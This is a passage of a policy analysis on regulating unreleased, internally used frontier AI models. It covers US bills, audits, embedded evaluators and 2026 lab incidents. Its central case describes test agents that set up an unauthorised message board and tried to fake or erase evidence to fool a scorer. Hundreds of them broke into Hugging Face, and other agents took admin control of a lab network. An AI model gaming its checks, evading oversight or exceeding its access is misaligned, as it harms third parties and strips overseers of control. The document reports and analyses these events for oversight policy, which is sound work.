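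The revenue test is also unclear about whether the $500 million must come from one system. If it must, the bill would not cover a new model in its first year, because the model earned nothing the year before. If revenue from older products counts, the largest labs would qualify immediately. Officials could then argue that the duties extend to every expensive model those labs run, including unreleased ones, though the phrase "available to a third party" suggests otherwise.

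Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's lead sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

### Models that never reach a review

None of these proposals clearly covers a model that a lab keeps to itself. Under a rule that applied only at release, OpenAI could have trained, tested and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without showing it to the government. If the company had instead used the model for a year to help build better ones, it would have had to submit only the models it decided to release.

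Some outside access to a model may not count as release. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "deploy" to exclude giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion is sensible for safety testers, but it would also apply to contractors who help a lab build an unreleased model. The Act would still cover that model because it has separate duties for internal use, but a law with the same definition and no such duties would not cover it.

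Supporters of release review can reasonably reply that labs need revenue, so they will eventually want to release most of the models they build, or models descended from them. If reviewers can ask at release how a lab trained and tested a model, the lab has a reason to be careful from the start. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA some of this information about training and testing.

The reply is weaker for a model that is more valuable to the lab for doing research than as a product. It also fails if the damage happens before the review. A release rule may be enough if nearly all the serious danger comes from customers, people who steal a public model's weights, and other outsiders.

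### Fear of a government that controls AI

Other critics worry more about officials' power than about gaps in the law. The Cato Institute argues that the executive branch already has too much freedom to punish AI companies. It can restrict a model without publishing its reasons, applying set criteria or offering an appeal, and a company that does not know the reasons cannot easily challenge them in court. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Cato thinks this could amount to jawboning, in which officials use threats to obtain an agreement that looks voluntary.

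Cato particularly fears pressure on speech. People use AI models to write, argue and look for information, and a president could punish a company for a model he considered "too woke" and call it a safety measure. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC also intends to pursue AI companies if it considers ideological bias in their models to be a deceptive practice, so it could pressure a company over safety and politics at the same time.

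Cato considers it urgent to define the government's powers, so these complaints are not a case against all legislation. A statute with limits like those in the FRONTIER Act would answer several of Cato's objections, but only if it also stopped officials from using other powers for the same purpose. Both that bill and Anthropic's draft try to do this.

Critics of new authority mostly argue about release, and none of those discussed here makes a direct case against overseeing research or internal use. Loesel (2026) comes closest in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. He argues that government "chokepoints" expand if nobody checks them. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services a year later. Regulators then turned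 registration into licensing by withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety.

Loesel expects a similar progression in the United States. Officials might first ask a lab to show that its model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. The government could insist on an answer because it could block the lab's revenue.

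His reasoning applies unevenly to internal use. A government that wants to influence public opinion gains little from controlling a model that only engineers see. But if a lab depends on AI to do its research, an official who could stop that research would have more power over the company than one who could delay a product. That official could also use this power to demand changes to the public model.

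### Whether existing powers are enough

President Trump says the government already has all the authority it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace of development. It is unclear which rules he meant, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Trump added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

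Acharya and Jackson report in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* that Trump also claimed his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. Cato sees that sort of personal discretion as the problem. Trump also objects to new restrictions on economic grounds, warning against killing "the Golden Goose", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. Reuters took his remarks to suggest that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. In December he still favoured "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

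The legal commentators Ball and Frazier (2026) also oppose a mandatory regime but read existing law very differently. In *Kicking the Tires*, published in May, they conclude that the president probably cannot force a lab to submit a model for vetting. The most likely legal basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and lets officials collect information about weaknesses in the country's industrial base. They argue that neither power fits the compulsory testing of a commercial AI model. They think courts would be even less likely to accept an order based on the other statutes they consider, which cover emergency economic powers and communications.

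Their proposal, which would need no new legislation, begins with a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before a model's general launch. CAISI would test the model and tell CISA if it found a serious cyber threat. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, CISA could draw on an existing response fund to help hospitals, local governments and businesses find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

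Ball and Frazier think labs would agree to testing because the public would blame a lab that skipped it if, for example, criminals then used its model to attack election systems. Cooperating would also help labs avoid a mandatory regime. The June executive order set up a voluntary review and the major labs now submit models to the testing centre, so the prediction has held up fairly well. But a lab has less reason to volunteer a model that nobody outside knows about, because the incentive depends on a public launch that could embarrass the company.

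Their plan is also meant to give other organisations a few weeks to strengthen their defences before a dangerous model becomes widely available. Hugging Face had no such warning in July, because OpenAI had not planned for its models to leave the test.

### Who answers for harm to outsiders

The July break-in is a difficult case for anyone who rejects new authority. Hugging Face was not a customer that could have declined to buy a product, and one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype. The FTC's reported investigation is the best evidence that existing powers cover such a case, but it began after the break-in, and the commission does not routinely inspect AI labs for unsafe experiments.

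Criminal law has a similar limit. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers intentionally or knowingly. It would cover an executive who ordered an AI agent to attack a competitor. But if an agent escaped from a badly designed test and entered another company's systems, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at the lab had intended it.

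Contracts can impose safeguards earlier. A cloud provider could refuse to run a lab's experiments unless the lab isolated them from the internet, and an insurer could charge more if unreleased models had broad permissions. The federal government could set similar conditions as a customer. These arrangements would need no regulator, and they could cover internal use in as much detail as both sides wanted. But a bystander has no contract with the lab, and a cloud provider may not want to offend one of its largest customers.

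Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, does more for bystanders. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that carelessly injures someone can owe damages whether the cause was a product or an experiment. A judge need not decide whether a model was "released", and a victim who sues can ask the court to make the lab hand over its records. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported. OpenAI's blueprint accepts liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this liability would back the blueprint's other duties with consequences, but objects that OpenAI states it only as a general principle.

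Liability for damages should make a lab more careful, but the effect weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a precaution costs $3 billion and removes a 1-in-200 chance of a disaster that would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But a company with $400 billion in assets cannot pay more than that, so its expected loss is only $2 billion. On financial grounds alone, it would skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a loss of $2 trillion.

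Victims must also discover who harmed them. People who use a public chatbot know which company runs it, but the target of a cyberattack might never learn that an unreleased model was responsible. In the example above, if victims could trace only half of such attacks to the lab, its expected loss would fall to $1 billion. People who prefer lawsuits to regulation therefore have a reason to support mandatory incident reports that cover internal models, so that victims can find out whom to sue.

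## Whether serious harm can begin before release

The case for acting before release depends on whether a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. Incidents in 2026 partly answered that question. Models broke into other companies' computers during internal tests, and at least two of those models were unreleased. None of the incidents did damage on the scale that the bills call catastrophic, and the remaining dispute is whether they are a sign of something much worse to come.

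### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two models were involved in the July 2026 break-in. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, a research prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, and the company never planned to release it. OpenAI had at first called it a "pre-release" model, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, a term that suggested OpenAI would release it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was commercial, but the copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the version customers use.

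The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

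On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

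METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports, such as one by Fortune (2026), had described them as looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answer to any task. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fake or erase the evidence. Hundreds of agents attacked another company to get round this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not built.

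| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in the cybersecurity tests gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's working systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own research network |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
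| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own models, and did so by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its agents had done outside the company.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also altered a private code collection, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.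 The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it to launch parts of the attack. They had stored stolen material in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI did not name. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported in November that OpenAI's models had also compromised Australian and Canadian government systems. If so, the harm extended beyond private companies. However, OpenAI and METR document the Hugging Face attack in far more detail.

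Both accounts have limits. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that labs facing cheaper competitors may have commercial reasons to stress the dangers of AI. That suspicion is hard to apply here because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew who was behind it.

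### A badly run test or a warning

On one reading of the break-in, OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. Dan Guido, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and have more ordinary remedies than people expect. On this reading, labs should build better sandboxes.

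The facts support much of this. OpenAI believes that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It also had several chances to stop them:

- In late May, agents in a training run gained internet access that they were not supposed to have, and an internal team noticed something similar at about the same time.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
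- On 5 July the company discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these incidents as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have prompted an earlier response.

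But bad engineering is a common reason for regulators to inspect dangerous work. Switching off safeguards, as OpenAI did, is a normal part of measuring what a model can do, which weakens the argument for a rule that starts at release. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written papers with researchers from the leading labs, think labs have often failed to deploy internal safeguards. A model may therefore be least protected while only its developer has it.

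The Korea Times opinion column *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026) accepts that the test was unrepresentative and caused no serious harm, but argues that AI can turn small human errors into large ones. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the break-in to a new aircraft falling on people on the ground during a test flight. Most companies can test a product privately without endangering strangers, but an AI agent that gets onto the internet can reach almost anyone.

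The case shows that a rule taking effect only at release would miss a real kind of harm, but it does not show how large that harm could become. It supports requirements for secure testing more directly than it supports a general power to halt training. Even without authority to stop the test, an outside evaluator who saw the alerts in June could have asked why it was still running.

### Incidents at other labs

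Other labs have reported similar failures, so the problem goes beyond one company's sandbox.

| Lab and date of disclosure | Models | Release status | What happened outside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 July | A model known for its mathematics results | Unreleased | It posted test results online against instructions |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Research prototype; GPT-5.6 Sol | Prototype never meant for release; Sol a commercial model | Break-in at Hugging Face |
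| Anthropic, 30 July | Opus 4.7; Mythos 5; an internal model | First two available to outsiders by then; third unreleased | Break-ins at three organisations |
| Google, 18 September | Gemini | Unclear | Break-ins at three companies |

Anthropic's breaches happened during badly configured tests that went back to April. A model that outsiders could use by the end of July may still have been unreleased when it caused harm, so the table probably understates the role of unreleased models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

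The evidence about Google is more limited. In the newsletter essay *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) dates the break-ins to May and notes that Google announced them four months later. If the models involved were already public, the case would provide little evidence about unreleased models, though it would still show that a lab can harm outsiders without knowing it.

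Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay suggests that Meta found a problem before launch, but it does not by itself show that the unreleased model harmed anyone outside the company.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often internal tests go wrong, because the labs chose what to disclose and do not publish how many tests they run. Four incidents in a few hundred risky tests would be alarming, but four in several million might suggest that containment usually works.

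### AI systems that do AI research

The worst outcomes that Stix and colleagues describe begin when a lab hands its research over to AI. Available measures suggest that labs have moved some way toward this, though people still direct the work.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models "lead", meaning they take charge of a piece of work under human supervision. The company put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures depend partly on the models' judgement. The index also measures who leads the work, which is only weak evidence of how much faster the work goes. When it reported the August figure in September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

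METR reached a less reassuring conclusion on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

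METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power. If the old pace is set at 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the 80% estimate implies that the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Most of the help came from models that assisted human researchers, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

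Unreleased models are central to this finding. METR's data included three that Anthropic trained between July and October and had not released. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 speed-up estimated earlier in the safety document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included data from newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Outsiders may therefore have trouble noticing an acceleration until after it has begun.

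METR's estimate warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement in messier work, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees reported in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys, partly because it had counted a missing answer as a "no".

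Readers also have to take much of the November report on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that he shared many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

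A faster pace is not the same as a runaway one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI into AI research is not yet self-sustaining. A simple model shows what that means. Suppose one month's worth of progress speeds up research enough to produce r further months' worth. That extra progress then produces r² more, and so on, so the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the total approaches two months' worth and the effect fades. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it. A lab could be moving much faster than before and still have an r well below 1.

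It is hard to know how far r might rise. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already passed the level its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

The findings support the view that if automated research becomes dangerous, the important steps will probably involve models that the public has not yet seen. They do not describe harm, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and a lab can speed up without its models sabotaging anything.

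### How far internal models are ahead

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used a chart from METR's report to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. For each day, he compared the best model that most employees could use with the best public one. From late February to late September, the internal model was ahead by an average of about five points on Anthropic's index. The average rises to 5.4 if he allows for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model from the public.

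Five points is probably a few months of progress. Epoch AI, which publishes the original version of the index, found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points take about four months, or two if the pace has doubled. The conversion is rough because the two indexes use different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

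Brinton's figure covers one company over seven months, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing or whether other labs have a similar one. A careful lab might also need a few months for testing, so the gap is only weak evidence that Anthropic is hoarding its best models. It is better evidence that reviewers who wait for release will start after months of internal use.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. If progress speeds up, a delay of the same number of months will mean a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that does little for research, such as building filters, preparing a user interface and dealing with lawyers. A lab that believes it is close to a decisive lead may decide that its engineers are more useful on other work. Public anger over lost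 jobs could give it another reason to keep its strongest models private.

Brinton would close the gap by allowing labs to use only publicly released models for their internal research. He thinks this would reduce secrecy and ease the race between labs while still letting them earn revenue. Patel proposes that a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. He presents this as an amendment to Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would not require a lab to release the model during the wait.

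The best objection to making release a condition of doing research is that some models may be too dangerous to release. A determined customer could keep trying until such a model helped make a biological weapon, and the rule would pressure labs to launch it sooner.

Patel replies that a lab that cannot control a model well enough to release it to customers should not let it build a more powerful one. He argues that anyone who distrusts the monitoring of customers should worry even more about agents that could tamper with the next model's training. He would give labs time to build safeguards before release and allow the public version to refuse to help with advanced AI research.

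His reply is convincing about models that might pursue goals of their own, since an unreliable model is dangerous wherever it runs. It is less convincing about misuse, because a model that follows its developer's instructions could still be unsafe to release if it would follow a terrorist's instructions too. A lab might reasonably trust its own researchers with that model.

A lab could also satisfy the rule without releasing the model it uses internally. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos internally as long as Fable, a related model, was available to the public. But an internal version can have more permissions and fewer restrictions than its public relative, so users of the public version might never encounter the internal version's harmful behaviour. Labs also have to test models before releasing them, so either rule would need to exempt testing, which is when the Hugging Face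 break-in happened.

### Theft of an unreleased model

A developer that uses a model carefully may still lose control of it if somebody copies the weights. Transformer argues that an employee could pass the weights to a foreign government, or that outside attackers could break in because AI companies' security is poor. A stolen helpful-only version would have no trained refusals for the thief to remove.

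Reports of "theft" from AI companies often describe distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a more capable one, usually by collecting the capable model's answers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading labs want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against Chinese theft and distillation. Keeping a model private makes distillation harder because outsiders cannot query it, but does not protect the weights from someone who has already got into the company's network.

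The July events show how such an opening could arise. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models gained administrator control over part of the company's research network. They also created connections that could have exposed a small part of the network to internet traffic. OpenAI later moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage and began changing the keys that protected them. This is evidence that internal agents can weaken the security around a lab's research, but not that anyone took a model.

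The risk of theft supports narrower government authority than automated research does. A government could require strong security from the moment a lab starts saving a model's weights, and send inspectors to check it, without deciding whether the model itself was safe to use.

### Evidence that could change the argument

The case for acting only at release would be weaker if an unreleased model caused deaths or damage on the scale that the bills describe. It would also be weaker if a model were proven to have secretly altered its successor, even if nobody had yet been hurt, because reviewers would then be examining a product that was compromised before they saw it. A confirmed attack with stolen, unreleased weights would count equally against a release-only rule. So would a growing gap between internal and public models, if labs were also sharing less about their internal models.

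Supporters of a halt power should become less confident if labs run more capable agents for several years without any of them reaching outsiders, or if the pace of research levels off even as AI does more of the work, which would suggest that r is staying low. A regulator that could stop a training run would also be less necessary if ordinary improvements in sandboxes and monitoring prevented further break-ins.

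These reassuring signs would be difficult to recognise at present. A year without reported incidents could mean that labs had fixed their tests, or that they had stopped announcing what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and both could remove information from what it published. Compulsory incident reports would therefore be as useful to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated as to someone who fears a catastrophe, because a good safety record would be hard to prove without them.

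## Whether an outside body can define, see and judge work inside a lab

An incident report is useful only if the law defines what a lab must report, outsiders can check that the report is complete, and somebody can judge what the incident means for safety. All three are harder when a model is used only inside the company that built it.

### Which models a rule covers

American proposals use five main kinds of trigger, often in combination.

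| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model that a lab trained more efficiently |
| Money spent | More than $100 million of computing in the AI Kill Switch Act | A cheap model that imitates an expensive one |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year in SB 53 | A company that sells nothing |
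| Measured capability | A score on a classified hacking benchmark in the June executive order | A danger that the benchmark does not measure |
| Extent of internal use | "Extensively" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Heavy use that a lab describes as testing |

Before a training run starts, a lab knows roughly how much computing power and money the run will take, so a rule based on either can apply from the first day. The lab can learn what the model can do only by testing it, and revenue may not arrive for another year.

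Computing power is the easiest of these to check, since officials can compare a lab's figures with its chips and cloud bills, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, which helps when the later training is large. But if a lab trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to make it expert at hacking, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold. Giving the model new tools and permissions would add nothing to the total.

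Financial thresholds are simple, but legislators have not settled on the amounts. The bill's June draft covered large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July text lowered that figure to $50 million and required companies to meet a spending test as well. In a May letter to the administration, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a threshold of either $100 million a year spent on computing for frontier training or $500 million a year in AI revenue, as reported in CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Because a lab would need to meet only one of those tests, the proposal would cover a lab that spends heavily but sells nothing.

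A capability trigger tracks the danger more closely. But nobody knows whether the rule applies until the model is tested, and only the lab can test it while it is private. A lab that wanted to avoid the rule could test late or halfheartedly. If the benchmark is classified, as under the June order, the developer also cannot be sure in advance whether its model will meet the threshold.

De Mooy suggests borrowing from export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths that brought a product under the rules and kept its assessment methods secret. It could do the same for AI, with a public threshold and classified tests for the models that cross it.

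The extent of internal use is closest to what worries people about unreleased models, but it is also the hardest to write into law. Kwon and Casper note that the same work can be both research and practical use. An agent that repairs a lab's training software, for example, does useful work for the company and also gives engineers data for improving the agent. A law that regulates all such work would burden ordinary experiments, while one that exempts everything a lab calls research would exempt most of the internal use that people worry about.

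Kwon and Casper's alternatives include starting an assessment when a lab gives a model a listed kind of task, connects it to a new high-stakes system, or reports a pattern of worrying behaviour. A law could, for example, name the first time a model changes the code that trains its successor. An inspector could check whether this had happened against a record of the model's permissions, which is much easier than deciding whether use has become "extensive". They warn that such criteria would be complicated to administer and would need updating as models improve.

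Even then, it can be unclear what counts as one system. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system as part of a changing network where models call other models, alter shared code and start training runs, so no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. OpenAI had meant each of the July agents to work alone, for example, but the danger came from what hundreds of them did together.

Retraining an internal model raises a similar difficulty because it does not fit the FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" well. The bill defines the term as a significant change in how a model is deployed, and it uses "deploy" to mean supplying a model to outsiders. The verifiers' supplemental reports partly make up for this, since they also cover changes to internal models.

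Defining an incident may take longer than defining a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a similar term in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The institute notes that four years after Congress passed that law, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

These problems are a reason to use two triggers in sequence. Officials could first identify the companies by computing power or spending, since both are visible early. A list of specific events, such as a model receiving a new permission or escaping from a sandbox, could then determine when a company must report or pause. Some dangerous models from small developers would still be missed, but officials would not have to measure a model's abilities before they could ask about it.

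### What the lab and its staff can report

The easiest way to learn about internal work is to ask the lab. A company's reports can draw on everything it knows, including test results that no outsider could reproduce, but they cannot include anything it has failed to notice. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the break-in at Hugging Face when it ended on 13 July, because it had not yet connected the attack with its own agents.

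A lab can also leave out information it doesn't want officials to see. Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential summaries by also requiring the underlying test data and methods. Labs can fairly object that an agency might leak trade secrets about how they build and test models. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already verify companies' claims while protecting trade secrets.

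Penalties would discourage concealment, but only if somebody discovers it. Kwon and Casper regard protection for whistleblowers as essential because people inside a company may be the only reliable source of information about a violation. An employee can also reveal a disagreement that an official report leaves out. For instance, anyone at OpenAI who disagreed with the decision to continue the hacking test after the alert of 27 June could have told a regulator that day, if one had been ready to receive such reports.

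The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for "a member of the public", presumably including a lab's employees, to report a critical safety incident. But the under secretary would not have to review reports from the public, so an engineer's warning could go unread. A separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, went to a House committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, no committee had held a markup, where members debate and amend a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

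Whistleblowers also have to see the problem and understand it. As AI takes over more of a lab's research, fewer people will watch each piece of work, so an AI agent may spoil an experiment without anyone noticing.

### What auditors can learn

Auditors have time and expertise that a busy employee may lack, but what they learn depends on what they may see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the material into four kinds:

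- structural information, such as safety policies and organisation charts;
- procedural information, such as system documentation and descriptions of controls;
- operational information, such as staff interviews and incident records;
- technical information, such as test results, logs and code.

They are writing about a company's own audit department, which would report to its board, but an outside auditor needs the same evidence. With only policies and procedures, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had a process for handling alerts. The auditor would need incident records or interviews to find out what staff did with the alert of 27 June, and logs to find out whether that was the right response.

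Fuller access improves an audit but also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model. Gomez and colleagues discuss limiting this risk by granting access in tiers, restricting how long it lasts, or having auditors work in a "clean room", a secure environment for examining sensitive material. The FRONTIER Act would let a lab forbid its annual auditor from copying documents and restrict the auditor's note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but a lab could also use them to slow down an awkward inquiry. As a safeguard, the bill would require its licensed verifiers to describe in their reports any material limit on what they could examine.

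Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit:

- A **model-level** audit examines what the model can do and whether its trained refusals and filters work. It gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it becomes outdated quickly as models and methods of attack change.
- A **system-level** audit examines the controls around the model, such as security for its weights, access to unreleased versions, monitoring and incident response. These controls change more slowly.
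- A **governance-level** audit examines who can approve or stop the work and whether warnings reach them. Its findings last longest, but it gives the least direct evidence about the model.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a lab would release about three between annual audits. Internal versions change faster, and Gomez and colleagues think some may not be feasible to audit individually. An annual audit is therefore better suited to checking a lab's security and chain of command than to certifying a particular model.

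### Evaluators and inspectors inside the company

An outsider who works at the lab every day could notice changes between audits. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5 reports that Anthropic planned to give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators too.

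It is unclear how far either company has put its pledge into practice. METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic is the closest published example, but METR released its findings on 5 November, so the work must have begun in August, before the essay. The legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November would make the voluntary pledge a legal duty.

METR's work shows both the value and the weakness of access by invitation. Its investigators studied unreleased models at Anthropic and read the July agents' reasoning at OpenAI, but both companies could remove information before publication. An evaluator in that position may learn a great deal but be unable to tell the public, or even Congress, why it matters.

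Embedded evaluators would have been more likely than visiting auditors to see the warning signs in June and early July and take them to senior managers. But they might have hesitated to press their concerns, because they would have worked with the company's staff every day and the company could have ended the arrangement.

A government inspector based in a lab would have a legal right to stay there. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that draws on nuclear and banking supervision, would place a team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and review safeguards while the lab was building each model. The proposal compares them with the Pentagon staff who work inside contractors' weapons factories. It would limit their work to national security, excluding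 business decisions and content moderation, which partly addresses the fear that a government would use inspectors to control what a model is allowed to output.

Inspectors could demand records that an invited evaluator would have to request, and could report to the government without the company's approval. But neither could learn everything by watching, because they could not tell a model's aims by reading its weights, and the agents' written reasoning may leave out important information.

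Inspectors would also have far too much to read. The July agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. A person reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to finish. Inspectors would have to use AI to find the suspicious ones, as METR did, and allow for the AI's mistakes.

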